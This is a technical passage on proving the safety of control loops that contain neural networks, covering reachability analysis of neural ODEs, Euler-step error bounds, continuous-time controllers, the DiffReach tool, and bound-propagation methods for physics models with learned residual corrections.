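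A linear neural ODE, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, has no boundaries between linear regions for a trajectory to cross. Its step map is one matrix times the state plus another times the action, so combining it with a ReLU controller gives an ordinary ReLU network, apart from rounding in the matrix entries. This helps explain why NNV was much faster with the linear neural ODE than with the nonlinear one in the cruise control comparison.

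Abate and colleagues represent a nonlinear ReLU network f as a hybrid automaton with one affine differential equation for each linear region. The automaton is an exact model and SpaceEx can analyse it, but the tool still has to compute how sets of states flow through the regions. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* identifies this computation as the bottleneck.

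### Enclosing the whole flow

Validated integration computes a set that provably contains the solution of a differential equation throughout a time interval. For hand-written equations, tools use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error bound. Taylor models also work when the equation's right-hand side, f, is a neural network.

The method rests on the fact that the solution satisfies

x(t) = x₀ + ∫ f(x(s)) ds, with s running from 0 to t

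The tool guesses a polynomial and a margin, substitutes them into the right-hand side, and checks whether the result lies within the guess. If it does, the true solution also lies within the guess. Otherwise, the tool widens the margin or shortens the interval.

A simple example is dx/dt = −x with x₀ = 1 and t from 0 to 0.1. The initial guess is that the solution is 1 − t, with an error between −0.01 and 0.01. Substituting this guess into the integral form of the equation gives 1 − t + t²/2, with an error of at most 0.01t in either direction. The difference from 1 − t therefore lies between −0.00005 and 0.006. Because this range is inside the guessed one, it is proven to contain the true difference for the whole interval. At t = 0.1 the enclosure is [0.89995, 0.906], and the true value is 0.9048. Substituting the narrower range again would tighten the enclosure further.

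CORA can enclose the flow of a neural ODE with zonotopes, as it does for hand-written equations.

Interval embeddings need much less computation. Jafarpour and colleagues follow only the lower and upper corners of a box, which turns a system with n state variables into one with 2n. A trajectory can leave the box only through a face, so it is enough for each variable's lower limit to move at the lowest rate found on that variable's lower face. A single trajectory of the doubled system then gives a box for every instant. CROWN supplies the bounds on the controller. A strict proof must also account for the numerical error in computing that trajectory.

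The drawback of using boxes is wrapping, a growing overestimate of the set they enclose. For a frictionless oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, the box's width in x grows at a rate equal to its width in y, and vice versa, so a square box grows by a factor of eᵗ. After one full turn, it is 535 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has returned to its original position.

The same principle works in discrete time if a network is the difference p − q of two increasing functions. On an interval from a to b, its output lies between p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a). *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds networks with this kind of structure, so that two ordinary forward passes give an enclosure, and trains them to keep the enclosure small. It also proves that the smallest enclosure available this way is as wide as the function's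 total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. Over a full period, a sine rises by 1, falls by 2 and rises by 1, so the smallest such enclosure has width 4, while the true range has width 2.

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, adapt interval embeddings to neural ODEs. One version propagates only the boundary of the initial set. The flow of a neural ODE is continuous and reversible, so it maps the boundary of the initial set to the boundary of the reachable set, and a box that contains this boundary contains the whole reachable set. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes these methods as faster but less tight than those that use more flexible sets.

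The boundary argument can fail when the plant has a sampled controller. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = u, the initial states are the interval [−1, 1], and the controller sets u to π(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) once per second, holding it constant between updates. After one second, the trajectories from −1 and 1 are both at 1, but the trajectory from 0 is still at 0. A box around the endpoints' final states would therefore miss the state at 0.

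### Neural ODEs in NNV

NNV computes the reachable set over the whole time interval for a neural ODE used as a plant model, whereas only the state at the final time matters for one used as a layer in an image classifier.

To choose a method for nonlinear neural ODEs, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, each with fixed and adaptive time steps, on a neural ODE trained to imitate a damped oscillator. Zonotopes with fixed steps took 34 seconds. Adding one state variable raised this to 146 seconds, and adding two raised it to 441. The other three methods took between 202 and 654 seconds without extra variables and exceeded the two-hour limit with two added. The four methods' sets differed only slightly in size, so the researchers used zonotopes with fixed steps from then on.

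They then compared NNV with other tools on neural ODEs without a separate controller network. The table shows some of the nonlinear cases.

| Neural ODE | Simulated time | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 10 s | 106.4 s | 58.9 s | 47.4 s |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140.2 s | 28.4 s | 7.5 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.1 s | 183.0 s | 3.2 s | 67.9 s |
| Cart and pole | 2 s | 3,065.7 s | 35.5 s | 834.7 s |

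Flow\* was the fastest tool on a linear spiral, at about 4 seconds, but timed out on every nonlinear neural ODE. JuliaReach computed smaller reachable sets than the other tools on all the nonlinear problems. On the cart and pole, the starting states varied by only 0.0001, so the times are weak evidence of how long the tools would take on larger initial sets.

GoTube extends the method of *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020), which turns reachability into a series of global optimisation problems. The set GoTube computes contains all reachable states only with a chosen probability, so its results are not proofs.

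In a further test on randomly generated networks, computation time depended most on the number of state variables in the neural ODEs and much less on the size of the input and output layers. By contrast, for linear bounds on discrete-time networks, width matters more than the number of state variables.

### Euler steps with a proved error margin

The alternative to enclosing the flow is to replace it with a finite network and bound the difference. Euler's method, the simplest way to integrate a differential equation, assumes that the rate of change stays constant for a short time h:

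x(t + h) ≈ x(t) + h·f(x(t), u)

This is a residual network, like the models that predict a change in the state. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and h is 0.01, ten copies of this network follow each copy of the controller, as in the taxiing example. If f is a ReLU network, the loop is piecewise linear, and every method in the earlier sections can handle it.

Taylor's theorem gives the error of one step. For each state variable, there is an instant s between 0 and h such that

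x(h) = x₀ + h·f(x₀, u) + (h²/2)·x″(s)

where x″ is the second derivative. Because u is constant, the chain rule gives x″ = f′(x, u)·f(x, u), with f′ the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to x. If x″ never exceeds M in size, the error of one step is at most

M·h²/2

For dx/dt = −x starting at x = 1, M is 1, so a step of h = 0.1 has an error limit of 0.005. The Euler step gives 0.9, and the true error is 0.0048.

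M has to hold at every state the flow passes through during the step, and these states aren't known in advance. The verifier can find a region that contains them with a crude version of the substitution test above. In the example, the trial region could be [0.9, 1]. The rate there lies between −1 and −0.9, so in 0.1 seconds the state falls by at most 0.1 and stays in the region.

Later steps pass on the errors of earlier ones. Let L be a limit on how strongly the rate of change reacts to an error in the state, counting both the direct effect on f and the effect through the controller. If the error is at most E before a step, then afterwards it is at most

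(1 + hL)·E + M·h²/2

Starting from zero, N steps give a total of at most

(M·h/2L)·((1 + hL)ᴺ − 1)

which is below (M·h/2L)·(e^(LT) − 1), where T = N·h is the simulated time. With M = L = 1 and h = 0.01, the limit is 0.0085 after one second and 0.72 after five. Halving h quarters the error of each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total only halves. The formula is pessimistic for loops that contract, because it assumes that every error grows.

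A verifier can avoid this formula by adding a disturbance between −M·h²/2 and M·h²/2 to every Euler step, as it would for wind. The bounds it computes then account for how the errors grow or shrink. They cover every trajectory of the neural ODE at the end of each step, though counterexamples may again be spurious.

More accurate integration methods also give finite networks. Some evaluate f twice per step and have an error proportional to h³ when f is smooth. But this error bound requires a third derivative, which a ReLU network lacks where its pieces meet. The Euler bound requires only that the slopes of f are bounded.

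### Neural ODEs and residual networks as stand-ins

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, use the same remainder to transfer proofs between a neural ODE and the residual network x + f(x), which is a single Euler step of length 1. They compute a set that contains every possible value of ½f′(x)f(x). Adding this set to the residual network's outputs gives a set that contains the neural ODE's outputs, and adding its negative to the neural ODE's outputs gives one that contains the residual network's.

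Their example is a fixed-point attractor with five state variables and tanh activations. CORA enclosed the neural ODE's trajectories in 20 zonotopes, one for each part of the time interval. It then bounded the error over each zonotope, and the researchers enclosed the results in a box. The box is needed for soundness as well as convenience, because the instant s in Taylor's theorem can differ between state variables.

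No entry of the error exceeded 0.064. They compared this with a bound adapted from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022). The bound multiplies the largest error by (e^L − 1)/L. With L = 3.62, the limit rises to 0.64 for every variable, and the volume of the error set is about 16 million times as large. The multiplier comes from replacing (1 + hL)ᴺ with e^(LT) in the accumulation formula. A single step doesn't need this replacement, and without it the multiplier is 1.

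Sayed and colleagues proved the safety property in both directions with the smaller error set, but both proofs failed with the larger one. Some outputs of the neural ODE lay outside the set computed for the residual network, so a proof without the margin would have been unsound.

Transferring a proof from the residual network to the neural ODE saves less work than it seems to, because the first step already encloses all the neural ODE's trajectories up to time 1. This enclosure contains the final states, so a verifier could check it directly against the safe set. The transfer is worthwhile if a rough enclosure is enough for the error bound but too loose to prove the safety property.

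Whether to verify the exact flow or the discrete model depends on how the engineers trained the neural ODE. *ResNet After All* shows that a neural ODE trained with overly coarse integration steps can lose much of its accuracy when integrated with a more precise method. In that case, the residual network with the training step fits the data but the exact flow predicts poorly, so a verifier should analyse the residual network as a discrete model, without an error margin.

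### An oscillator that appears to stand still

Suppose that a plant oscillates as

x(t) = cos(2πt/h)

and that a sensor records it every h seconds. Every sample is exactly 1. Halfway between samples, the state is −1. With velocity as a second state variable, the exact discrete-time model is g(x) = x, because after a full period every state is back where it started. A dynamics network could learn this model with no error at all, and a verifier would correctly prove that x equals 1 at every step. If the states below 0 are unsafe, the plant is unsafe during half of every period.

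The proof also needs a bound on how far the state can move between samples, which neither unrolling more steps nor using a more precise verifier provides. If x never changes faster than V, it is never more than V·h/2 away from its value at the nearest sample. Discrete-time safety therefore extends to all times if every sampled state is more than V·h/2 away from the unsafe set. In the example, V is 2π/h, so the required distance is π and the proof fails, as it should. Sampling 100 times per period reduces the required distance to 0.03.

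The limit V must come from a source other than the sampled model, such as the machine's physics or maximum speed. A neural ODE provides it through f, and validated integration also encloses every state between samples. An Euler step of length h would also reveal the problem, since its error limit of M·h²/2 is about 20 here. But the training data limit what a neural ODE can capture. If the recordings contain only ones, f = 0 fits them as well as the true oscillation does.

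### Controllers that act continuously

Some controllers update so often that a better model is one that acts at every instant. The joining then works again, but on rates of change instead of steps:

dx/dt = f(x, π(x))

If f and π are both networks, the right-hand side is one network, and the closed loop is a single neural ODE. The controller and plant are not separated by a held action, because the controller updates its action continuously instead of keeping it constant between time steps.

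In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak studied this case for the taxiing aircraft, with hand-written equations as the plant. In each cell of a 128 × 128 grid like Cai and colleagues', they fitted a linear function to the camera-based controller and added an error margin, which gave CORA a simple differential equation to analyse.

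The fit has to hold wherever the aircraft goes during a time step, even if the aircraft leaves its cell. The researchers simulated sample trajectories, drew a region around their start and end points, and enlarged it. CORA's intermediate sets had to stay inside that region. If they didn't, the researchers enlarged it again and repeated the fit.

| Controller updates per second | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Continuous |
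|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

At fixed rates, a shorter control period means more rounding to whole cells, as in Cai and colleagues' braking example. A continuous controller has no control period, so the analysis can use longer time steps.

The 84% figure is not yet proven, because it depends on error margins for the fitted functions that are mostly unverified. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues checked the margins with α,β-CROWN and nnenum, a verifier based on star sets, but the checks were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells. Most of the α,β-CROWN queries timed out even with a 12-hour limit. The tools confirmed most of the remaining margins but showed that a few were too small, with errors exceeding them by about 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the share of safe cells only to 83%, but most of the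 checks still didn't finish.

### DiffReach

Keyi Shen and Glen Chou introduced DiffReach in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. DiffReach combines Taylor models for the flow with CROWN for the networks. It accepts equations or networks for both the plant and the controller, in continuous or discrete time.

Ordinary Taylor models can have any number of polynomial terms, which suits graphics processors badly. DiffReach keeps only a constant, a linear part and an error interval:

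x = c + Az + I

In this expression, z stands for the initial state and time, and an optional term captures some curvature. The expression's size depends only on the number of state variables, so a graphics processor can handle many such expressions in parallel.

At each controller update, CROWN bounds the action between two linear functions of z. DiffReach gives them the same slope, so that together they again form a constant, a linear part and an interval. This can reduce precision, as parallel lines did in the scalar loop, but it preserves the link between state and action. The tool then appends u to the state as a variable with zero derivative and integrates over the control period in smaller steps. If f is a network, CROWN bounds it too.

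Shen and Chou compared the computed sets with 100,000 simulated runs on larger systems. Simulation always underestimates the true set, so the ratios in the last column overstate how loose the computed sets are. Both larger plants appear to be given by equations.

| System | State variables | Horizon | DiffReach | Simulation | Width compared with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 100 steps of 0.02 s | 0.20 s | 2.25 s | 1.37 (average over positions) |
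| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 100 steps of 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 1.09 s | 1.75 and 1.96 (tip of the arm) |
| Ten-joint arm, 512 pieces | 40 | 100 steps of 0.01 s | 0.39 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 and 1.44 (tip of the arm) |

A single quadrotor with 12 state variables took 0.14 seconds, so having six times as many variables increased the time by less than half. On the single quadrotor's equations, immrax, a tool based on interval embeddings, was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of the sets it computed became infinitely large.

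The experiments include one continuous-time loop in which both the plant model and the controller are networks. A robot pushes a T-shaped object, and five state variables describe the object's position and angle and the pusher's position. The neural ODE and the controller each have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Shen and Chou trained them with a penalty on the size of the computed sets, which made the sets much tighter with a slight loss of accuracy. The planner on the real robot arm uses a separate discrete-time network and replans about ten times per second.

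Long horizons remain difficult in continuous time. For a quadrotor modeled by equations and controlled by a neural network, the median volume of the computed sets was 1.9 times that of the simulated sets over the standard horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces along the three angles reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24%.

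A discrete-time network for the quadrotor stayed at a ratio of 1.9 even over the longest horizon. But it predicts only the three position coordinates, while the continuous-time plant has 12 state variables, so continuous time may not be the only cause of the difference.

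## Physics equations with a learned correction

Engineers often know most of a plant's physics and lack only a few effects, such as the air that one drone blows onto another. A grey-box model keeps the known equations and adds a network for the rest:

x(t+1) = p(x, u) + r(x, u)

Here p is the physics, written as one time step, and r is a residual network trained on what p misses.

*Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC* (2026) builds such a model for a flying robot from recorded real-world data. For each pair of consecutive measurements, the method runs p from the first and compares the prediction with the second. Suppose p predicts a velocity of 2.00 metres per second after 0.02 seconds, but the robot reaches only 1.97. The network then learns to predict the missing acceleration of −1.5 metres per second squared. It outputs only linear acceleration because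 p's main error is there.

Since r learns everything that p misses, it also learns to correct the error of the integration method. If p is an Euler step, a proof about p + r at the sampled instants needs no separate margin for Euler error. But the verifier has to use the same p that was used in training. Switching to a more accurate integrator afterwards can make the model worse, because r still corrects the old error.

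### Which tools can handle the sum

The simplest case is linear physics, p = Ax + Bu. If the controller and the residual network have one hidden layer each, h and k, the joined step is

x′ = Ax + BW₂h + V₂k + constants

where W₂ and V₂ are the output weights of the controller and the residual. The physics amounts to two skip connections, one from the state and one from the controller's hidden layer, and adds no activations. With ReLUs in both networks, the loop stays piecewise linear. A tool that accepts only plain chains can carry the sum Ax + Bu past the residual, using two extra ReLUs per state variable in each of the residual's hidden layers.

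| Physics p | Residual r | MILP | Bound propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ReLU | Exact | Relaxes the ReLUs |
| Piecewise linear, such as a cart that stops at a wall | ReLU | Exact, with extra binary variables for p | Relaxes the ReLUs and p |
| Linear | tanh | Needs piecewise-linear bounds on every tanh | Relaxes every tanh |
| Sines or products | ReLU | Needs piecewise-linear bounds on p | Relaxes the ReLUs and p |

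In the last two rows, an MILP can still prove safety, but its counterexamples may be spurious.

Bound propagation also supports more types of controller. Akinwande and colleagues tried several tools on the twelve problems of the 2025 competition, in which all the plants are given by equations. OVERT and the polyhedral enclosure method, which both use MILP, supported only four, mainly because most of the other controllers were not ReLU networks. CLIPPER supported all twelve and solved ten. On the cart with a rotating weight, it took 0.7 seconds, while both MILP tools took more than nine minutes. No tool solved the quadrotor with 12 state variables. A residual network would add nodes of a kind CLIPPER already handles in the controller.

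### Bounds for a sine and a product

A vehicle with speed v and heading θ moves sideways by Δt·v·sin θ in one step. To bound this term with linear functions, a verifier can split it into s = sin θ and z = v·s.

Between 0 and π the sine bends downwards, so, as with tanh, the secant (the line through the two ends of the curve) is a lower bound and any tangent is an upper one. For θ between ℓ and u,

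sin θ ≥ sin ℓ + (θ − ℓ)·(sin u − sin ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

sin θ ≤ sin d + (θ − d)·cos d

where d is any angle in the range. Between −π and 0 the secant is the upper bound and the tangent the lower one. If the range includes angles on both sides of zero, Li and colleagues use tangents for both bounds. For θ between −1 and 1, for example, sin θ lies within 0.04 of the line 0.881θ.

For the product, they use the four McCormick inequalities:

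v·s ≥ s_min·v + v_min·s − v_min·s_min

v·s ≥ s_max·v + v_max·s − v_max·s_max

v·s ≤ s_min·v + v_max·s − v_max·s_min

v·s ≤ s_max·v + v_min·s − v_min·s_max

An MILP can impose all four at once. Bound propagation needs one lower and one upper bound, so it picks one of each or takes a weighted average.

Suppose the speed is between 4 and 6 metres per second and the heading between 0 and 0.5 radians. With d = 0.25, the bounds on the sine are

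0.958θ ≤ s ≤ 0.969θ + 0.006

and since s lies between 0 and 0.48, the bounds on the product are

z ≥ 4s and z ≥ 0.48v + 6s − 2.88

z ≤ 6s and z ≤ 0.48v + 4s − 1.92

At v = 5 and θ = 0.25, the true sideways speed is 1.24, and the bounds are 0.96 and 1.47. Over a time step of 0.1 seconds, this gap makes the position uncertain by 5 centimetres. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from bounding the product, since the range would still be 1.00 to 1.47 with an exact value for the sine. At the midpoint of the ranges of v and sin θ, each bound on the product is off by a quarter of the product of the ranges' widths, here 2 × 0.48 / 4 = 0.24. Halving both ranges therefore divides this error by four.

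A verifier can also relax v·sin θ as a whole. In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around a chosen point and bound the remainder using second derivatives. Around v = 5 and θ = 0.25, standard interval arithmetic bounds the remainder between about −0.34 and 0.25, while its true range is about −0.28 to 0.22. Their method moves from the chosen point to the actual state one variable at a time. While v changes, θ is still exactly 0.25, so the second derivative cos θ is a single number instead of a range. This narrows the bound to between −0.33 and 0.24. The gain is small here, but they prove that their bound is never looser than the standard one if the box of states is centred on the chosen point.

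Splitting a term into single operations can give tighter bounds than relaxing the whole term. Akinwande and colleagues compared the two on a unicycle model, whose equations contain v·cos θ and v·sin θ. Splitting gave a reachable set at step 15 with less than a third of the volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. They used the same number of optimisation steps for every version and did not subdivide the problem in any of them. CLIPPER relaxes whole terms and can use the time this saves to subdivide the problem.

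### Bounding the physics and the correction together

Suppose the state x lies in [−1, 1], the physics equation gives p = 2x, the learned correction is r = −x, and the next state is p + r. Bounding the two terms separately gives [−2, 2] for p and [−1, 1] for r, and therefore [−3, 3] for the next state. But p + r = x, so the next state actually lies in [−1, 1]. If the verifier repeats the separate calculation, the range triples at every step and reaches [−243, 243] after five steps, although the true state never changes.

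A backward pass adds the coefficients 2 and −1 at x and gets the exact answer. With a ReLU network as the correction, it also has to choose the lower slopes well. The same r is

r(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If the linear lower bound on each ReLU has slope α, the joint bounds are ±(2 − α). They are exact when α = 1. When α = 0, they are twice as wide as the exact bounds but still tighter than the separate bounds.

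The learned correction often cancels part of what the physics equations predict. If the equations for a rolling cart leave out friction, p keeps the velocity constant and r might subtract a tenth of it at every step. The real velocity then falls to 12% of its initial value after 20 steps. Bounding p and r separately adds the tenth to the range instead of subtracting it, so the computed velocity can reach 6.7 times its initial value after 20 steps.

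The physics equations and the network can be combined, even if they use different kinds of mathematics internally, by writing each as a linear function of the same variables plus an error margin. The linear functions can then cancel, and only the margins add up. Shen and Chou use this method in DiffReach to connect equations and networks.

Fang and colleagues likewise compute linear approximations with error margins for both equations and networks, so one could add an equation's approximation to a network's to cover a grey-box model. Their method handles systems with up to 168 state variables and can recompute its plan up to 67 times per second. However, it designs a feedback policy around a planned path and doesn't check an already trained controller network.

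### The residual test on a cart and pole

The second cart-and-pole test by Chen and colleagues uses the model described earlier, with linear physics, a residual network r and a disturbance w of up to 0.05 in each state variable:

x′ = Ax + Bu + r(x, u) + w

The matrices A and B contain the slopes of the cart-pole equations at the origin. Each time step lasts 0.05 seconds. The residual network has five inputs, 50 tanh neurons and four outputs. Chen and colleagues trained it on random samples from the full equations, so it corrects errors in the linear approximation, not unknown effects in a real machine. The controller has four inputs, 100 ReLU neurons and one output, and imitates a conventional optimising controller.

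The pole starts between 0.262 and 0.312 radians from upright. At 0.3 radians, sin θ is only 1.5% smaller than θ, and cos θ is 4.5% smaller than 1, so the linear model is already fairly accurate there.

With backward bound propagation, analyzing three steps took 2.22 seconds in one pass and 1.01 seconds step by step. The one-pass boxes were tighter, consistent with the paper's theorem, but after the third step, only 0.15 seconds into the motion, both analyses were too loose to use.

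Chen and colleagues point out that backward bound propagation uses a weaker relaxation than the linear programs that gave informative bounds for 30 steps in their first test. The disturbance probably matters too. It can shift the angle by 0.05 radians in either direction at every step, so three steps can spread the angle over roughly 0.3 radians, six times the width of the initial range, and even a perfect verifier would report a large set. The first test had no disturbance and used a different network and different starting states, so comparing the two tests doesn't show whether the residual form made verification easier or harder.

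If the residual network had used ReLUs instead of tanh, the whole loop would have had an exact MILP encoding with at most 150 binary variables per step.

### Residual models on drones and vehicles

No proof published from 2024 to 2026 appears to cover several steps of a vehicle, drone or robot with a controller network, physics equations and a learned residual in the same loop. Residual models are common on such machines, but their guarantees usually come from restricting the residual.

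*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) describes several systems that add a learned correction, called a residual, to physics equations. Neural Lander and NeuralSwarm, two earlier systems for quadrotors, force the residual to be smooth and use that smoothness to establish stability. KNODE-MPC leaves the residual unrestricted and passes the model to an optimiser that chooses the actions. The paper's controller tracked its path as well as KNODE-MPC while using a twentieth of the computation.

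A simple stability argument shows why smoothness helps. Suppose the physics and controller together shrink the distance between any two trajectories to at most 80% per step. If the residual's output changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of change in the state, including the state's effect through the action, the complete loop shrinks the distance to at most 90% per step. This argument needs only a limit on the residual's slope, but it bounds the residual separately from the rest of the loop. For p = 2x and r = −x it gives a factor of 3, so it can't show that a correction stabilises the loop.

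*Stable Fiber-Koopman Residual Dynamics for Environment-Constrained Robust Control* (2026) also limits the slopes of its residual, then analyses the stability of the combined model. It cites a vehicle path-tracking method with a learned residual that reduced sideways error by up to 69% under persistent disturbances. That figure measures tracking accuracy and is not a safety guarantee.

Verification of vehicle models is more advanced when the whole plant is a ReLU network. In *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) study a simulated car that has to stay in its lane. They look for a set of states where, from each state, some allowed action keeps the car in the set. The method divides the safe states into small boxes and repeatedly removes those from which it can't find a way back into the remaining set, which must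 end because there are finitely many boxes. The checks use interval bounds and mixed-integer programs whose size grows linearly with the number of neurons. Linear physics equations with a ReLU correction would fit the same programs, because the physics adds only linear terms.

### How much a small correction helps

A residual with small outputs helps bound propagation, because its relaxation errors are usually small too. For example, if the residual is r = 0.01·N(x), where N is a neural network, any error in the bounds on N is divided by 100 before it reaches the next state. An MILP still needs a binary variable for every unstable ReLU in N, however small the output, so it benefits instead from a network with few unstable ReLUs.

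A learned correction can come from a large network even when its output is small. The residual network in *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026) has two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Its last layer starts at zero, so before training the full-size network outputs zero and the model matches the known physics exactly. Over 20 steps, an exact encoding would need up to 10,240 binary variables for the residual alone. By comparison, the dynamics network that Dai and colleagues used for a 3D quadrotor has only 20 hidden neurons in total.

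A linear physics model, Ax + Bu, doesn't reduce the number of linear pieces that the learned residual needs. Subtracting Ax + Bu from any ReLU model of the complete plant gives a residual model that bends in the same places and has the same errors. Adding Ax + Bu back to any residual model also preserves its bends and errors. For a given accuracy, the minimum number of pieces is therefore the same for the residual as for the complete model.

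A linear physics term, Ax + Bu, can still reduce the number of neurons needed, because the network then has to supply only the correction. The 3D quadrotor has 12 state variables, but the two hidden layers in Dai and colleagues' network have 10 neurons each. Without a skip connection, the network's predicted next states are limited to a ten-dimensional slice of the state space. Adding the linear term could therefore matter a great deal for networks this small. Their quadrotor model had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for their other two plants, and the MILP solver could not handle a larger network.

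The physics term p must be nonlinear to remove curvature from the residual r. If p contains the correct sine, r doesn't have to approximate it with ReLUs, but the verifier has to bound the sine instead. This can be worthwhile for an MILP, because with piecewise-linear bounds like those of Sidrane and colleagues, a few binary variables per sine may replace dozens of ReLUs, though the encoding is no longer exact. Products are a bigger concern, as the vehicle example showed, because the error in bounding them depends on the widths of both factors' ranges and grows quickly as the reachable set spreads.

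If the learned correction r is very small, the verifier can remove the correction network from the loop. It first proves that every output of r lies between −ε and ε throughout the region, then analyses the physics equations p with a disturbance of at most ε. Suppose that p and the controller give x′ = 0.9x, and ε is 0.02. The disturbance then extends the computed range of x by at most 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in each direction, however long the loop runs. The verifier has to check r only once, provided that the loop can't leave the checked region during the analysis.

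*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) likewise represents unknown effects on a small Crazyflie drone as disturbances. The method learns the disturbances during operation instead of assuming a large range in advance, so it restricts the learning controller less. Its reachability analysis uses zonotopes and linearised equations. Unless the analysis also bounds the linearisation error, it in principle holds only while the drone tilts slightly.

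Replacing r with a disturbance loses the correction's dependence on the state. For p = 2x and r = −x, the bound on p + r is again [−3, 3]. This shortcut therefore works only if the physics and controller are safe without the correction.
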